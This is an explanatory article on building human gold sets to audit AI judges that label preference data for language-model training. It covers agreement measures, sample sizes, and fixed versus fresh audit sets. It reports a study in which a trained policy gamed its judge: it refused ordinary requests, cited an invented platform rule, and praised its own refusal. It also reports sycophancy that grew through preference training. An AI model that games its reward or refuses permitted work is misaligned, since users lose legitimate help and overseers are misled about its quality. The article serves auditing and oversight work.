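# Building and refreshing human gold sets for auditing AI-labeled preference data

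## What a human gold set checks in AI-labeled preference data

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models use them late in training, once a model can follow instructions, to move it toward the answers people would choose. People used to make all of these choices, but in many pipelines a second AI model now makes them, and humans label only a small sample or nothing at all. The human-labeled sample, called a gold set, is used to find out how often and where the AI labels differ from what people prefer.

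### One round of training

The policy is the current version of the model being trained. In each round, it answers a batch of prompts, usually several times each. A judge, which is an AI model with written instructions on what counts as a good answer, then picks the better answer in each pair of answers to the same prompt. The policy trains on these picks, and the next round starts with the updated policy.

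The Japanese model family LLM-jp-4 is a current example of the labeling steps. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) drew four responses to each prompt from the model they were training. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or, on a separate set of safety prompts, from 1 to 5 for safety. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one in the pair, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. They discarded helpfulness pairs whose best response scored 6 or less or whose scores differed by less than 2 points, and any pair in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. None of these steps used human preferences. LLM-jp-4 went through them once. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a version with three rounds, in each of which the current policy generates new responses and a scoring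 model sorts them into new pairs.

Developers can turn the picks into training in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method behind both of those examples, adjusts the policy itself, so that the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The older way is to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score, and then to optimize the policy for a high score. For a prompt $x$, a picked response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the reward model learns by minimizing

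$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nothing in this expression depends on whether $y_w$ deserved to win. A wrong pick can even pull harder than a right one. The strength of the pull is $\sigma(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w))$, which is above one half when the pick contradicts the scores that the reward model already gives, and below one half when it agrees with them. So a reward model that has learned the right order gets a stronger push from the mislabeled pairs than from the correct ones. DPO has the same form, with log-probabilities from the policy in place of the scores.

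### Why an AI does the labeling

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relied on paid labelers to pick the better response. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI picks but did not compare the two kinds. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared them in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from the language model PaLM 2, then asked people to evaluate the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the AI-labeled policy to the starting model 71% of the time and the human-labeled policy to the starting model 73% of the time. When they compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. In a test of harmless dialogue, 88% of the AI-labeled policy's responses were harmless, compared with 76% of the human-labeled policy's.

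With quality about equal, the choice came down to price. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, in 2023 prices. The AI figure covers two readings of every pair, with the responses in swapped order, because the judge sometimes favored a response for its position. The human figure covers 304 words of reading at a commercial rate but excludes the cost of training labelers or hiring experts, so the true gap was probably wider. AI labels also arrive sooner. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) says human labeling "remains a key bottleneck", partly because labelers are costly to coordinate, and a developer who needs new labels every round pays that cost each time.

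In *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), a jury of language models scored the responses, and the final preference set held about 700,000 conversations. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used scores from a single commercial judge to build 12,204 preference pairs for one model and 14,679 for another. Its developers lacked the resources to collect human preference labels, so they have no human reference for how good the judge's picks were.

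### What goes wrong when nobody checks

AI judges normally make some errors. With the best prompts Lee and colleagues tried, the judge matched the human preference on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. The 78% is close to the rate at which human labelers agree with one another on summary pairs, roughly 73 to 77%, but it somewhat overstates how well the judge compares with humans because the test kept only the summary pairs on which labelers had felt sure of their choice.

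A consistent bias in the judge does more harm than scattered mistakes, which mostly add noise, because training rewards whatever the judge prefers and the policy gets better at producing it. Developers filter for some known biases, such as length, but a filter only helps against a bias that somebody has already noticed. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a length bias in its unfiltered preference data, and the LLM-jp-4 rule on response length exists for the same reason.

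*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an AI judge's errors can go unnoticed. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for the true standard, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and trained policies against the smaller judges. Most policies reached the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them. When that judge scored answers without reasoning first, gpt-oss-120b rated the policy's answers lower and lower as training went on. When the judge reasoned first, the ratings from gpt-oss-120b rose too, which looked like success until the researchers read the output. One policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, make up a platform rule that forbade them, and append a note praising its own refusal. All 100 examples the researchers inspected by hand followed this pattern. The same policy beat a baseline model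 about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

Anyone who asked for a 350-word essay and got an invented rule against essays would have spotted the problem at once, but two strong AI judges missed it. This is the best argument for using human labels in the gold set instead of a bigger model's. It also matters for real pipelines, since gpt-oss-120b labeled the LLM-jp-4 data. The risk there was much smaller because that policy trained once, on a finished set of pairs, and couldn't learn to exploit the judge over a thousand steps.

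Average scores can also hide the damage. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a model for English and eight Indic languages, and in the second round they optimized it against a judge with fixed weights. In that round, the model lost about two thirds of its F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, on extracting answers from supplied Indic passages, while its instruction following on supplied passages rose by about five points. An average over tasks could therefore have looked healthy. The result comes from one run and one language. Raj and colleagues suspect that a comparison for helpfulness favors an elaborate answer over a short verbatim one, but they have not measured this, and the reward included other terms. Human labels on a sample of extraction pairs would test their suspicion.

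Later rounds can carry such a habit forward. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sided with users for the sake of agreement more than twice as often after preference training, and that the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning stage that followed. The judge was not the main cause in that case, since pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less of the habit than pairs from a heuristic without a judge. Repeated training also does not always strengthen a habit. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), a small model went through repeated cycles of preference training on persona traits such as misanthropy, and the traits did not amplify when every cycle restarted from the initial model. A pipeline that continues from the last policy lacks that protection, so the developer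 has to check whether its errors compound.

### Gold labels and what an audit is

A gold label is the human preference on a pair. It is the reference for checking the judge, although it can be wrong. The gold set is the set of pairs with these labels. Auditing the judge means comparing its picks with the gold labels. The simplest measure is judge–human agreement, the share of pairs on which the two match.

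Some researchers use "gold" for an AI reference, as Liu, Yu and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b. This works well for controlled experiments, but in an audit it means checking one model against another, and both may make the same mistakes.

An audit set also differs from the human labels that help to build a judge or reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used both human and AI labels over eight iterations of work on a reward model, and ended with 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. People supplied "gold" labels for validation and language models supplied "silver" labels for training. The team also used the gold labels to choose which version of the reward model to keep, to identify its weak spots and find more training pairs of that kind, and as worked examples in the AI labelers' prompts. These uses make sense for building a good reward model, but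 they make the labels unsuitable for an audit, because a judge that has seen the answers will agree with them more often than it agrees with people on new pairs. The team kept a separate human-labeled set as a sanity check, which is the part of their work closest to an audit set.

Public benchmarks for judges can't replace a gold set either, because they use pairs that somebody else chose, from other models' responses. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as scores on the best-known benchmark, RewardBench, rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on seven newer benchmarks did not reliably improve. The judge in the Indic case had outscored a much larger model on two public benchmarks, but the round of training against it still made extraction much worse.

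Even on a private set, measuring agreement may not reveal which judge will fail in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how well each of their judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples from the same source as the judges' training data. On a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 100, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, helped by written rubrics, scored 89.7, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge learned to exploit it, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge kept improving under gpt-oss-120b, in at least one case by using the trick with invented rules. A difference of a few points in agreement on a convenient set of old pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training, and the choice of pairs matters at least as much as the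 number of labels.

### An invented pipeline, and its auditor's choices

A hypothetical pipeline with invented numbers illustrates these choices. Each round, its policy produces responses to prompts in five categories, and the judge labels 20,000 pairs.

| Category | Share of pairs | Judge-labeled pairs per round |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 50% | 10,000 |
| Writing | 20% | 4,000 |
| Coding | 15% | 3,000 |
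| Maths | 10% | 2,000 |
| Safety-relevant requests | 5% | 1,000 |

The auditor, whoever is responsible for checking the judge, can pay for 600 human labels a round, or about one for every 33 pairs. At the 2023 prices from Lee and colleagues, labeling every pair in a round would cost about $1,200 with the judge and about $13,400 with humans. The 600 audit labels would cost about $400. Those prices are for short summaries. Code and maths take longer to label and often need an expert, so an audit that includes them would cost more.

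With 600 labels to spend, the auditor has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. What should the audit measure, and how small a drop in the judge's performance does it need to detect? The answer decides whether 600 labels are enough.
2. Should the same labeled pairs serve in every round, or should people label new ones from the current policy, given that the judge's errors can change as the policy does?
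3. How many of the labels should go to each category? Safety-relevant requests make up only a twentieth of the pairs, and a mistake there may matter more than one in general chat.
4. Which pairs within a category should people see: a random draw, or more of the ones on which the judge seems unsure?
5. Who should label them, with what instructions, and what happens when two labelers disagree?
6. When has a gold set stopped telling the auditor anything about the pairs now in use, and how should a new set take over without breaking the comparison with earlier rounds?
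7. What result is bad enough to hold back a category's pairs, change the judge or stop the round?

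## Deciding what to measure and how many labels it takes

The auditor needs to measure judge–human agreement on the pairs that will train this round's policy. Agreement on other pairs is easier to measure but can be quite different.

An AI judge can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges mark answers to biology questions as right or wrong. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The second judge had a similar gap. On maths questions the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The judges were assessing correctness, not preference. Two successive versions of one policy are also more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so a judge's accuracy probably changes less from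 round to round, but only measuring it can confirm this.

The judge's side of the comparison should be the label stored in the training data, not the result of a new call to the judge. The software that turns a judge's reply into a label also makes mistakes, and the resulting wrong labels train the policy just as wrong judgments do. In an experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, two judges debated each pair. The program counted any first-round reply it could not read as a vote for the first response, and it kept no record of how often that happened.

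### Why a correlation between scores can mislead

Many judges score responses one at a time, and a common check is to correlate their scores with reference scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how badly this check can mislead. In a small pilot, Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, supplied the reference scores, so the pilot used no human labels. Across all the answers, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.70, which most teams would be happy with.

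Landesberg then used the judge to choose the best of the four answers to each prompt, and measured how much of the possible gain it recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $Q$ is the average reference score of the answers chosen by the judge, at random, or with perfect knowledge. Recovery was 2.2%. The judge found the best of four answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

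The two results are compatible because some prompts get good answers from almost any model and others get bad ones. Both scorers' scores reflect this, so they rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. That raises the correlation but doesn't help with choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.29, and the judge gave equal scores to 69% of the pairs. Suppose four answers to a prompt have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives them all the same high score is right that the answers are good overall, but its choice among them is random, with an expected quality of about 0.74.

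The 2.2% is rough because it comes from 24 prompts, and Landesberg treats it as preliminary. The main experiment had 5,000 prompts, with four answers to each from two sizes of Llama model, and GPT-5 as the judge. The overall correlation was 0.47, the correlation within prompts was 0.27, and recovery was 21.0%. The reference scores came with an existing dataset, apparently the one described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where GPT-5 supplied them. If so, the main experiment had no human labels either, and it compared GPT-5's scores with other scores from GPT-5. The study is good evidence that a high correlation can go with poor choices. It can't show how well any judge matches people, and it did not train a policy on the judge's choices.

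Preference training depends on the choice between two answers to one prompt, so an audit should measure that choice directly. Judge–human agreement on pairs does this, because both responses answer the same prompt and the prompt's difficulty cancels out. However, easy pairs can inflate agreement. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt in the main experiment, agreement on which of two answers was better rose from 67.6% to 88.2% with the same judge.

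### Drawing from the pairs that training uses

The sampling frame is the list from which the auditor draws pairs for human labeling. It should be the list of pairs that go into training after all selection steps are complete.

Four responses to a prompt make six possible pairs, but Liu and colleagues usually trained LLM-jp-4 on only one, the highest-scored response against the lowest-scored. An auditor who draws two of the four responses at random will mostly get pairs that are closer in quality, which are harder to judge. When GPT-5 gave two answers equal scores, Landesberg had it compare them side by side. Its choice matched the reference on 66.3% of the pairs with a small gap in reference quality and 94.1% of those with a large gap. Random pairs will therefore probably make the judge look worse than it is on the training pairs.

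The auditor can't simply correct for this, because selection also works in the other direction. If four answers are equally good, the highest-scored one is the one the judge overrates most. Picking extremes therefore gathers some of the judge's worst mistakes into the training set. The size of that effect depends on the judge and the policy, so it is simpler to sample the right pairs in the first place.

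Other selection rules change what the label means. *CantoneseLLM v2* ranked responses by the judge's scores, the language of the model's reasoning, and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. The preferred response also had to have the longer final answer. If the top candidate didn't, the next eligible one replaced it, so some labels come from the length rule and not from the judge. An auditor should compare the gold label with the final label, because the policy is trained on it, and keep the judge's scores to see where a wrong label came from.

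Filters can also remove most of the data. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes a preference set for questions about EU financial regulation, in which three AI judges scored two answers to each of 2,134 questions. All three preferred the same answer on 858 questions. The pipeline kept the 359 of these (16.8% of all questions) where at least one judge also saw a large difference between the answers. Human labels on the 359 would test the training pairs but provide no information about the other 1,775 questions.

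Dropped pairs can't mislead the policy, since it never trains on them, but dropping them can leave gaps in what it learns. If a judge can't tell good answers from bad ones on some topic, it scores them alike, the filter drops them, and the topic disappears from training even if no label is wrong. A separate sample of about 50 dropped pairs is enough for a first look, with a margin of error of 12 to 14 points. If people see a clear winner in most of them, the filter is discarding useful data. This result should stay out of the main agreement figure, because the policy doesn't train on these pairs. The invented pipeline trains on all 20,000 of its pairs, so all 600 labels can go to the main sample.

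### Agreement, kappa and Youden's J

Raw agreement, written $p_o$, is plain judge–human agreement with no allowance for lucky guesses. A judge that flips a coin gets 50%, so some researchers prefer measures that put guessing at zero. Cohen's kappa is the most common:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The term $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the humans use each label. If the judge chooses the first response 60% of the time and the humans choose it 50% of the time, then $p_e = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

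Youden's J comes from medical testing, and it is the scale behind Fiedler's biology results:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

For pairs, sensitivity is how often the judge chose the first response when the human chose it. Specificity is the same rate for the second response.

Suppose people label 400 pairs, with the two responses in random order and no ties allowed:

| | Humans prefer the first | Humans prefer the second |
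|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the first | 150 | 50 |
| Judge prefers the second | 50 | 150 |

Raw agreement is 300 out of 400, or 75%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.25 divided by 0.5, which is 0.5. Sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75, so J is also 0.5. Kappa and J match because random order puts about half of the gold labels on each side. This makes $p_e$ one half, so both measures equal $2p_o - 1$, even if the judge itself leans toward the first position. All three measures therefore give the same information, and raw agreement is the easiest to explain. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for a rescaled version of J when judges rate single responses, but they accept plain accuracy for pairs. Whether 75% is a good result depends on how often people agree with one another.

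Both agreement and kappa depend on how ties are counted. Suppose people call 80 of the 400 pairs a tie, the judge never does, and it matches the human choice on 240 of the other 320. Agreement is 75% and kappa is 0.5 if the ties are left out, but 60% and 0.33 if they count as disagreements.

Published figures sometimes mix the two conventions. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and reports that raw agreement overstates their ability by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench, a benchmark whose human labels include ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511, but with two balanced choices, 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.70. Norman and colleagues explain the gap by saying that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but three equally common labels give a chance agreement of one third, less than the one half for two. More likely, their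 agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, which has two choices that they put in random order, the same judge had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.898, close to the 0.912 that $2p_o - 1$ gives.

Large differences in how often AI judges declare a tie also change both raw and chance-corrected agreement, according to *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compared eight judges on answers that contain advertising. Auditors should therefore report how many pairs they counted and how they handled ties, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

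Agreement, kappa and J also diverge when the labels are unbalanced. RewardBench originally lists the preferred response first in every pair. If an auditor keeps that order, a judge that chooses the first response 95% of the time has 95% agreement, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero. J is undefined because there are no pairs on which people preferred the second response. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are unbalanced by design, and kappa can drop sharply on such sets even when raters almost always agree. For pairs, shuffling the order of the responses fixes the imbalance.

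Shuffling can't help when the judge labels single responses as safe or unsafe, as a safety filter does, because unsafe responses are usually rare. Collot and colleagues compare two such judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke the rules. One judge had 90% accuracy but missed 36 violations, while the other had 85% accuracy and missed 20. The second judge has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49) despite its lower accuracy, because J gives violations as a group the same weight as the far more numerous harmless responses. An auditor checking a safety filter should report J or the two error rates used to calculate it.

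### Which way the judge errs

None of these measures separates scattered mistakes from consistent bias, which is more harmful. With 600 labels and 75% agreement, the judge and the humans disagree on 150 pairs. If length doesn't affect these disagreements, the judge should have chosen the longer response in about 75 of them, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside 63 to 87. If it instead chose the longer response in 95 and the shorter in 55, agreement would still be 75%, and kappa and J would still be 0.5, but the judge would be favoring longer responses by far more than chance would likely produce. It would have chosen the longer response 40 more times than people did across the 600 pairs, or 6.7 percentage points more often.

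This comparison is better than measuring the judge alone, because people often prefer longer answers too, sometimes for good reasons. It is also better than relying on somebody else's test of the same judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured length preference on pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. Positive scores mean the judge preferred the longer response. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Norman and colleagues tested the same three models on MT-Bench pairs and found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of them (below 0.004). The two studies used different pairs and formulas, so both could be right, but an auditor who had read only one would expect the wrong length preference in some pipelines.

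*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length preference in three of four AI judges and warns that accuracy against human preferences can hide such differences between judges. Each gold label should therefore come with the length of both responses and the order in which the judge saw them. Order can influence even a very repeatable judge. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts every time they ran but clearly favored one position.

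The rules used to select preference pairs limit what an auditor can detect by counting how often humans chose the longer or shorter response when they disagreed with the AI label. *Olmo 3* capped the length difference at 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn pairs, so an audit of those pairs could detect length bias only for differences up to that size. Under the *CantoneseLLM v2* rule, the preferred response always has the longer final answer, so in every disagreement the human must have chosen the shorter one. The count would be one-sided whether or not the judge favored longer answers, and the auditor would have to use the judge's own scores instead.

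### How many labels

A sample of $n$ randomly drawn pairs gives an agreement figure with a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true agreement. At 75% agreement, the margins are:

| Human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.5 points |
| 400 | ±4.2 points |
| 600 | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The number of pairs in the round hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 600 labels would give about the same margin for 200,000 pairs as for 20,000. Published intervals fit the formula. Yang and colleagues report a judge with 74.2% accuracy on 1,997 Chatbot Arena pairs, with an interval from 72.2% to 76.1%. Using kappa doesn't improve precision. Kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so its margin is twice as wide, about ±0.07 with 600 labels.

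The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Liu and colleagues sometimes took two pairs from one prompt, when several responses tied for the lowest score. A judge that misreads a prompt is likely to get both pairs wrong, so labels on both provide less information than labels on two pairs from different prompts. The auditor can avoid this by drawing at most one pair per prompt.

Detecting a change takes many more labels than estimating a level, because both rounds' figures have sampling error. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the test would catch a real fall of the given size four times in five. For two independent samples and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of labels in each is about

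$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Reliably detecting a fall from 75% to 70% takes about 1,250 labels in each round, or 2,500 in total. With 600 in each, the auditor would miss that fall about half the time. To be reliably detected with 600 labels a round, the fall would have to be a little over 7 points, from 75% to just under 68%.

The auditor can do better by changing the comparison. These are the labels needed for a 5-point difference, at the same power and false-alarm rate:

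| Comparison | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| This round against last round, with separate samples | 1,250 in each |
| This round against a fixed standard of 75% | 610 |
| Two judges on the same pairs, where exactly one is right on 15% of them | 470 |

A fixed standard has no sampling error, so the invented pipeline's 600 labels are just about enough to detect a drop in agreement to 70% when the auditor's minimum is 75%. But somebody has to choose the standard and defend it. Comparing two judges on the same pairs takes even fewer labels, because pairs that both judges get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. Yang and colleagues used a paired test of this kind to compare successive versions of the same judge. This helps the auditor choose a replacement judge, but it does not show whether the current judge has got worse since the last round.

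Much smaller samples can catch a large failure. Landesberg and Narayan suggest collecting 50 to 200 labels for each new policy to check whether a judge's scores, once adjusted to match reference scores, still have the right average. Their test flagged a policy built to give bad answers, whose quality the adjusted scores overstated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. For agreement, 50 labels give a margin of error of 12 points, and 200 give 6. That is enough to detect a large drop in a judge's agreement, but it would miss a decline of two or three points a round for several rounds.

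These numbers are for the whole gold set, and any single category has fewer labels and a wider margin of error. Combining human labels with the judge's ratings can reduce the number of human labels needed. For instance, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) allocates more human ratings to the kinds of evaluation where the model's ratings are hardest to predict.

Repeated audits also produce false alarms. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is run against a fixed standard in each of ten rounds, it has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm, even if the judge exactly meets the standard in every round. The auditor can use a stricter test, which needs more labels, or respond to a first alarm by labeling another few hundred pairs before changing anything. The second option needs fewer labels in most rounds, but an alarm delays the round until the extra labels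 are ready.

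## A fixed set or fresh pairs from each round's policy

The auditor of the invented pipeline could label 600 pairs in round 1, keep them, and run the judge on the same pairs in every later round. If the judge is frozen and deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same verdict on the same pair, the result of this check can't change. Judge–human agreement on $n$ stored pairs is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[v(x_i,y_i,y_i')=h_i\big].$$

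Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the two stored responses, $v$ is the judge's pick and $h_i$ is the gold label. The bracket is 1 if the pick matches the gold label and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't depend on the current policy, so if agreement was 75% in round 1, it will still be 75% in round 10, even if by then the policy refuses every request and cites an invented rule.

A fresh gold set consists of pairs drawn from the current round and newly gold-labeled, so the audit result can change when the policy changes. It can also change for reasons unrelated to the judge.

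| What changed since the last round | Fixed set | Fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same result | Same result, within sampling error |
| The judge has a new version or prompt | Result can move | Result can move |
| The policy writes a new kind of response that the judge misreads | Same result | Result falls |
| The policy's responses are closer to one another in quality | Same result | Result falls |
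| Different people label the pairs, or their instructions change | Same result | Result can move |

A fixed set therefore detects only changes in the judge. It is not enough on its own for a pipeline whose main risk is that the policy learns to exploit the judge.

### What a fixed set is good for

A judge can change when developers rewrite its instructions or move to a newer model, or when the provider of a hosted model updates it. Fiedler notes that guidance for practitioners already recommends running a new judge on the same human-labeled data as the old one. Because both judges label the same pairs, the sample size calculated earlier, 470 human labels, is enough to detect a 5-point difference between them.

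A fixed set is also cheap to reuse. At the 2023 prices quoted earlier, running the judge again on 600 pairs costs about $36, compared with about $400 for new human labels. Because the gold labels stay the same, differences in results between rounds can't come from new labelers with different habits.

Agreement on a fixed set can shift slightly even when the judge hasn't changed, because many judges aren't fully deterministic. Landesberg and Narayan had to run GPT-5 at temperature 1.0, which leaves some randomness in its output, because the model offered no lower setting at the time. The auditor can measure this noise by running the unchanged judge twice. Suppose 30 of the 600 verdicts differ between the two runs. If each is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, agreement will usually move by less than 1.8 points between runs, so only a larger change would suggest that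 the judge has changed. Each rerun should also include the software that turns the judge's reply into a label, because an update can break that too. The 600 pairs remain useful only as long as developers don't use them to improve the judge.

A fixed gold set is enough for a pipeline that trains only on a finished collection of pairs, however many times it reuses them. LLM-jp-4, for example, went through preference training once, on such a collection, so a random sample of those pairs would have represented the full preference training set. Once the policy writes new responses to train on, a fixed set may no longer represent the training data.

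### How the judge's errors move with the policy

A fixed set can stop being valid even when the prompts stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish two problems. In a distribution shift, the prompts change, say from mostly cooking questions to mostly tax questions. In a transport failure, the prompts can be identical, but the policy answers them differently, and that difference changes how the judge's biases affect its judgments. It is called a transport failure because a relationship measured on one policy's answers fails to carry over, or transport, to another's.

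Length bias shows how this happens. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of the pairs where they prefer the longer response, but only 55% of the pairs where they prefer the shorter one. In round 1, people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, so overall agreement is $0.6 \times 85 + 0.4 \times 55 = 73\%$. The policy trains on these labels and learns to pad its answers. By round 5, the longer response is often just the more padded one, and people prefer it in only 40% of pairs. Agreement is now $0.4 \times 85 + 0.6 \times 55 = 67\%$. The prompts and the judge are unchanged, and a fixed set from round 1 still gives 73%.

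Landesberg and Narayan tested for transport failure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five policies answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt, which served as the base policy
- the same model and system prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a modified system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a policy designed to give confusing, low-quality answers

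A cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, gave every answer a score $S$, and GPT-5 supplied reference scores $Y$ from 0 to 1. Using a sample of the base policy's answers, the researchers fitted a curve $f$ that predicts $Y$ from $S$. For each of the other four policies, they checked whether the average residual, $Y - f(S)$, was zero. A negative average means the adjusted judge scores are too high for that policy.

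Three of the four policies passed, including the larger model and the one with the modified prompt. The unhelpful policy failed, with an average residual of −0.31, although all four policies had answered the same prompts.

This result gives some support to both designs. It shows that transport failure can be large even when the prompts stay the same, but also that a change of model size or system prompt needn't cause it. An auditor could therefore argue that labels from round 3 are good enough for round 4. That argument calls for caution. The reference came from GPT-5, not from people, so a bias that GPT-5 shares with GPT-4.1-nano would not show up in the residuals. The test also measures only an average, and Landesberg and Narayan warn that a policy can pass it while the judge is wrong about particular groups of answers. For example, if a judge is too generous to chat answers and too harsh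 on code, its errors could average to zero.

The most important difference is that none of the five policies had trained on the judge's picks. Repeated preference training rewards a policy for the kind of answer that GPT-4.1-nano overrates, and the larger Llama model had not been trained that way. Three passes among policies without this training are therefore weak evidence about a policy in its fifth round.

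In a smaller experiment by Landesberg and Narayan, GPT-4o-mini scored its own solutions to programming problems, and unit tests, which run the code to see whether it works, provided the reference. The average residual was −0.065, so the adjusted scores were too high by 6.5 points on a scale of 100. That error is far smaller than 0.31, but this time the reference didn't come from another AI model, and the answers were ordinary.

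### When old labels can stand in for new ones

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that mark answers right or wrong. It states that for human labels from one collection to remain valid for another, the judge's error rates, given the true label, must be the same in both. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones in the old collection, it must do the same in the new one. The share of correct answers can change.

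When the condition holds, old labels can correct the judge's results on new data. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the judge accepts, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The true share of correct answers is then

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The denominator is Youden's J. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge with the error rates above and varied the share of correct answers in the labeled collection from 25% to 75%, while keeping it at 50% in the new data. The corrected estimates remained unbiased throughout, unlike those from three other ways of using the labels. However, the simulation assumed that the judge had the same error rates in both collections, so it can't show how often this is true of real judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues consider the assumption plausible because developers normally use the same judge and instructions on both collections,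 but they acknowledge that differences in response length, style or type of prompt may change the error rates.

For an audit of preference pairs, the condition is circular. The two responses appear in random order, so people prefer the first in about half of the pairs in every round, and allowing that share to change doesn't help. The judge's error rates must still be the same on old and new pairs. With balanced labels, equal error rates mean equal agreement, so the auditor would have to assume that agreement hasn't changed in order to use old labels to find out whether it has.

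The biology results from Fiedler show how far the condition can fail with real models. For both judges, the gap is too large to be chance:

| Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B | J on Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.46) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.51) |

If half the answers had been correct, Mistral Large would have been right on about 55% of Gemma's answers and 69% of Qwen's. An auditor who checked it only on Qwen would have thought it mediocre, and one who checked it only on Gemma would have rejected it. These are correctness labels, and successive rounds of one policy probably differ less than Gemma and Qwen do. Still, the result shows that using the same judge and instructions isn't enough to satisfy the condition.

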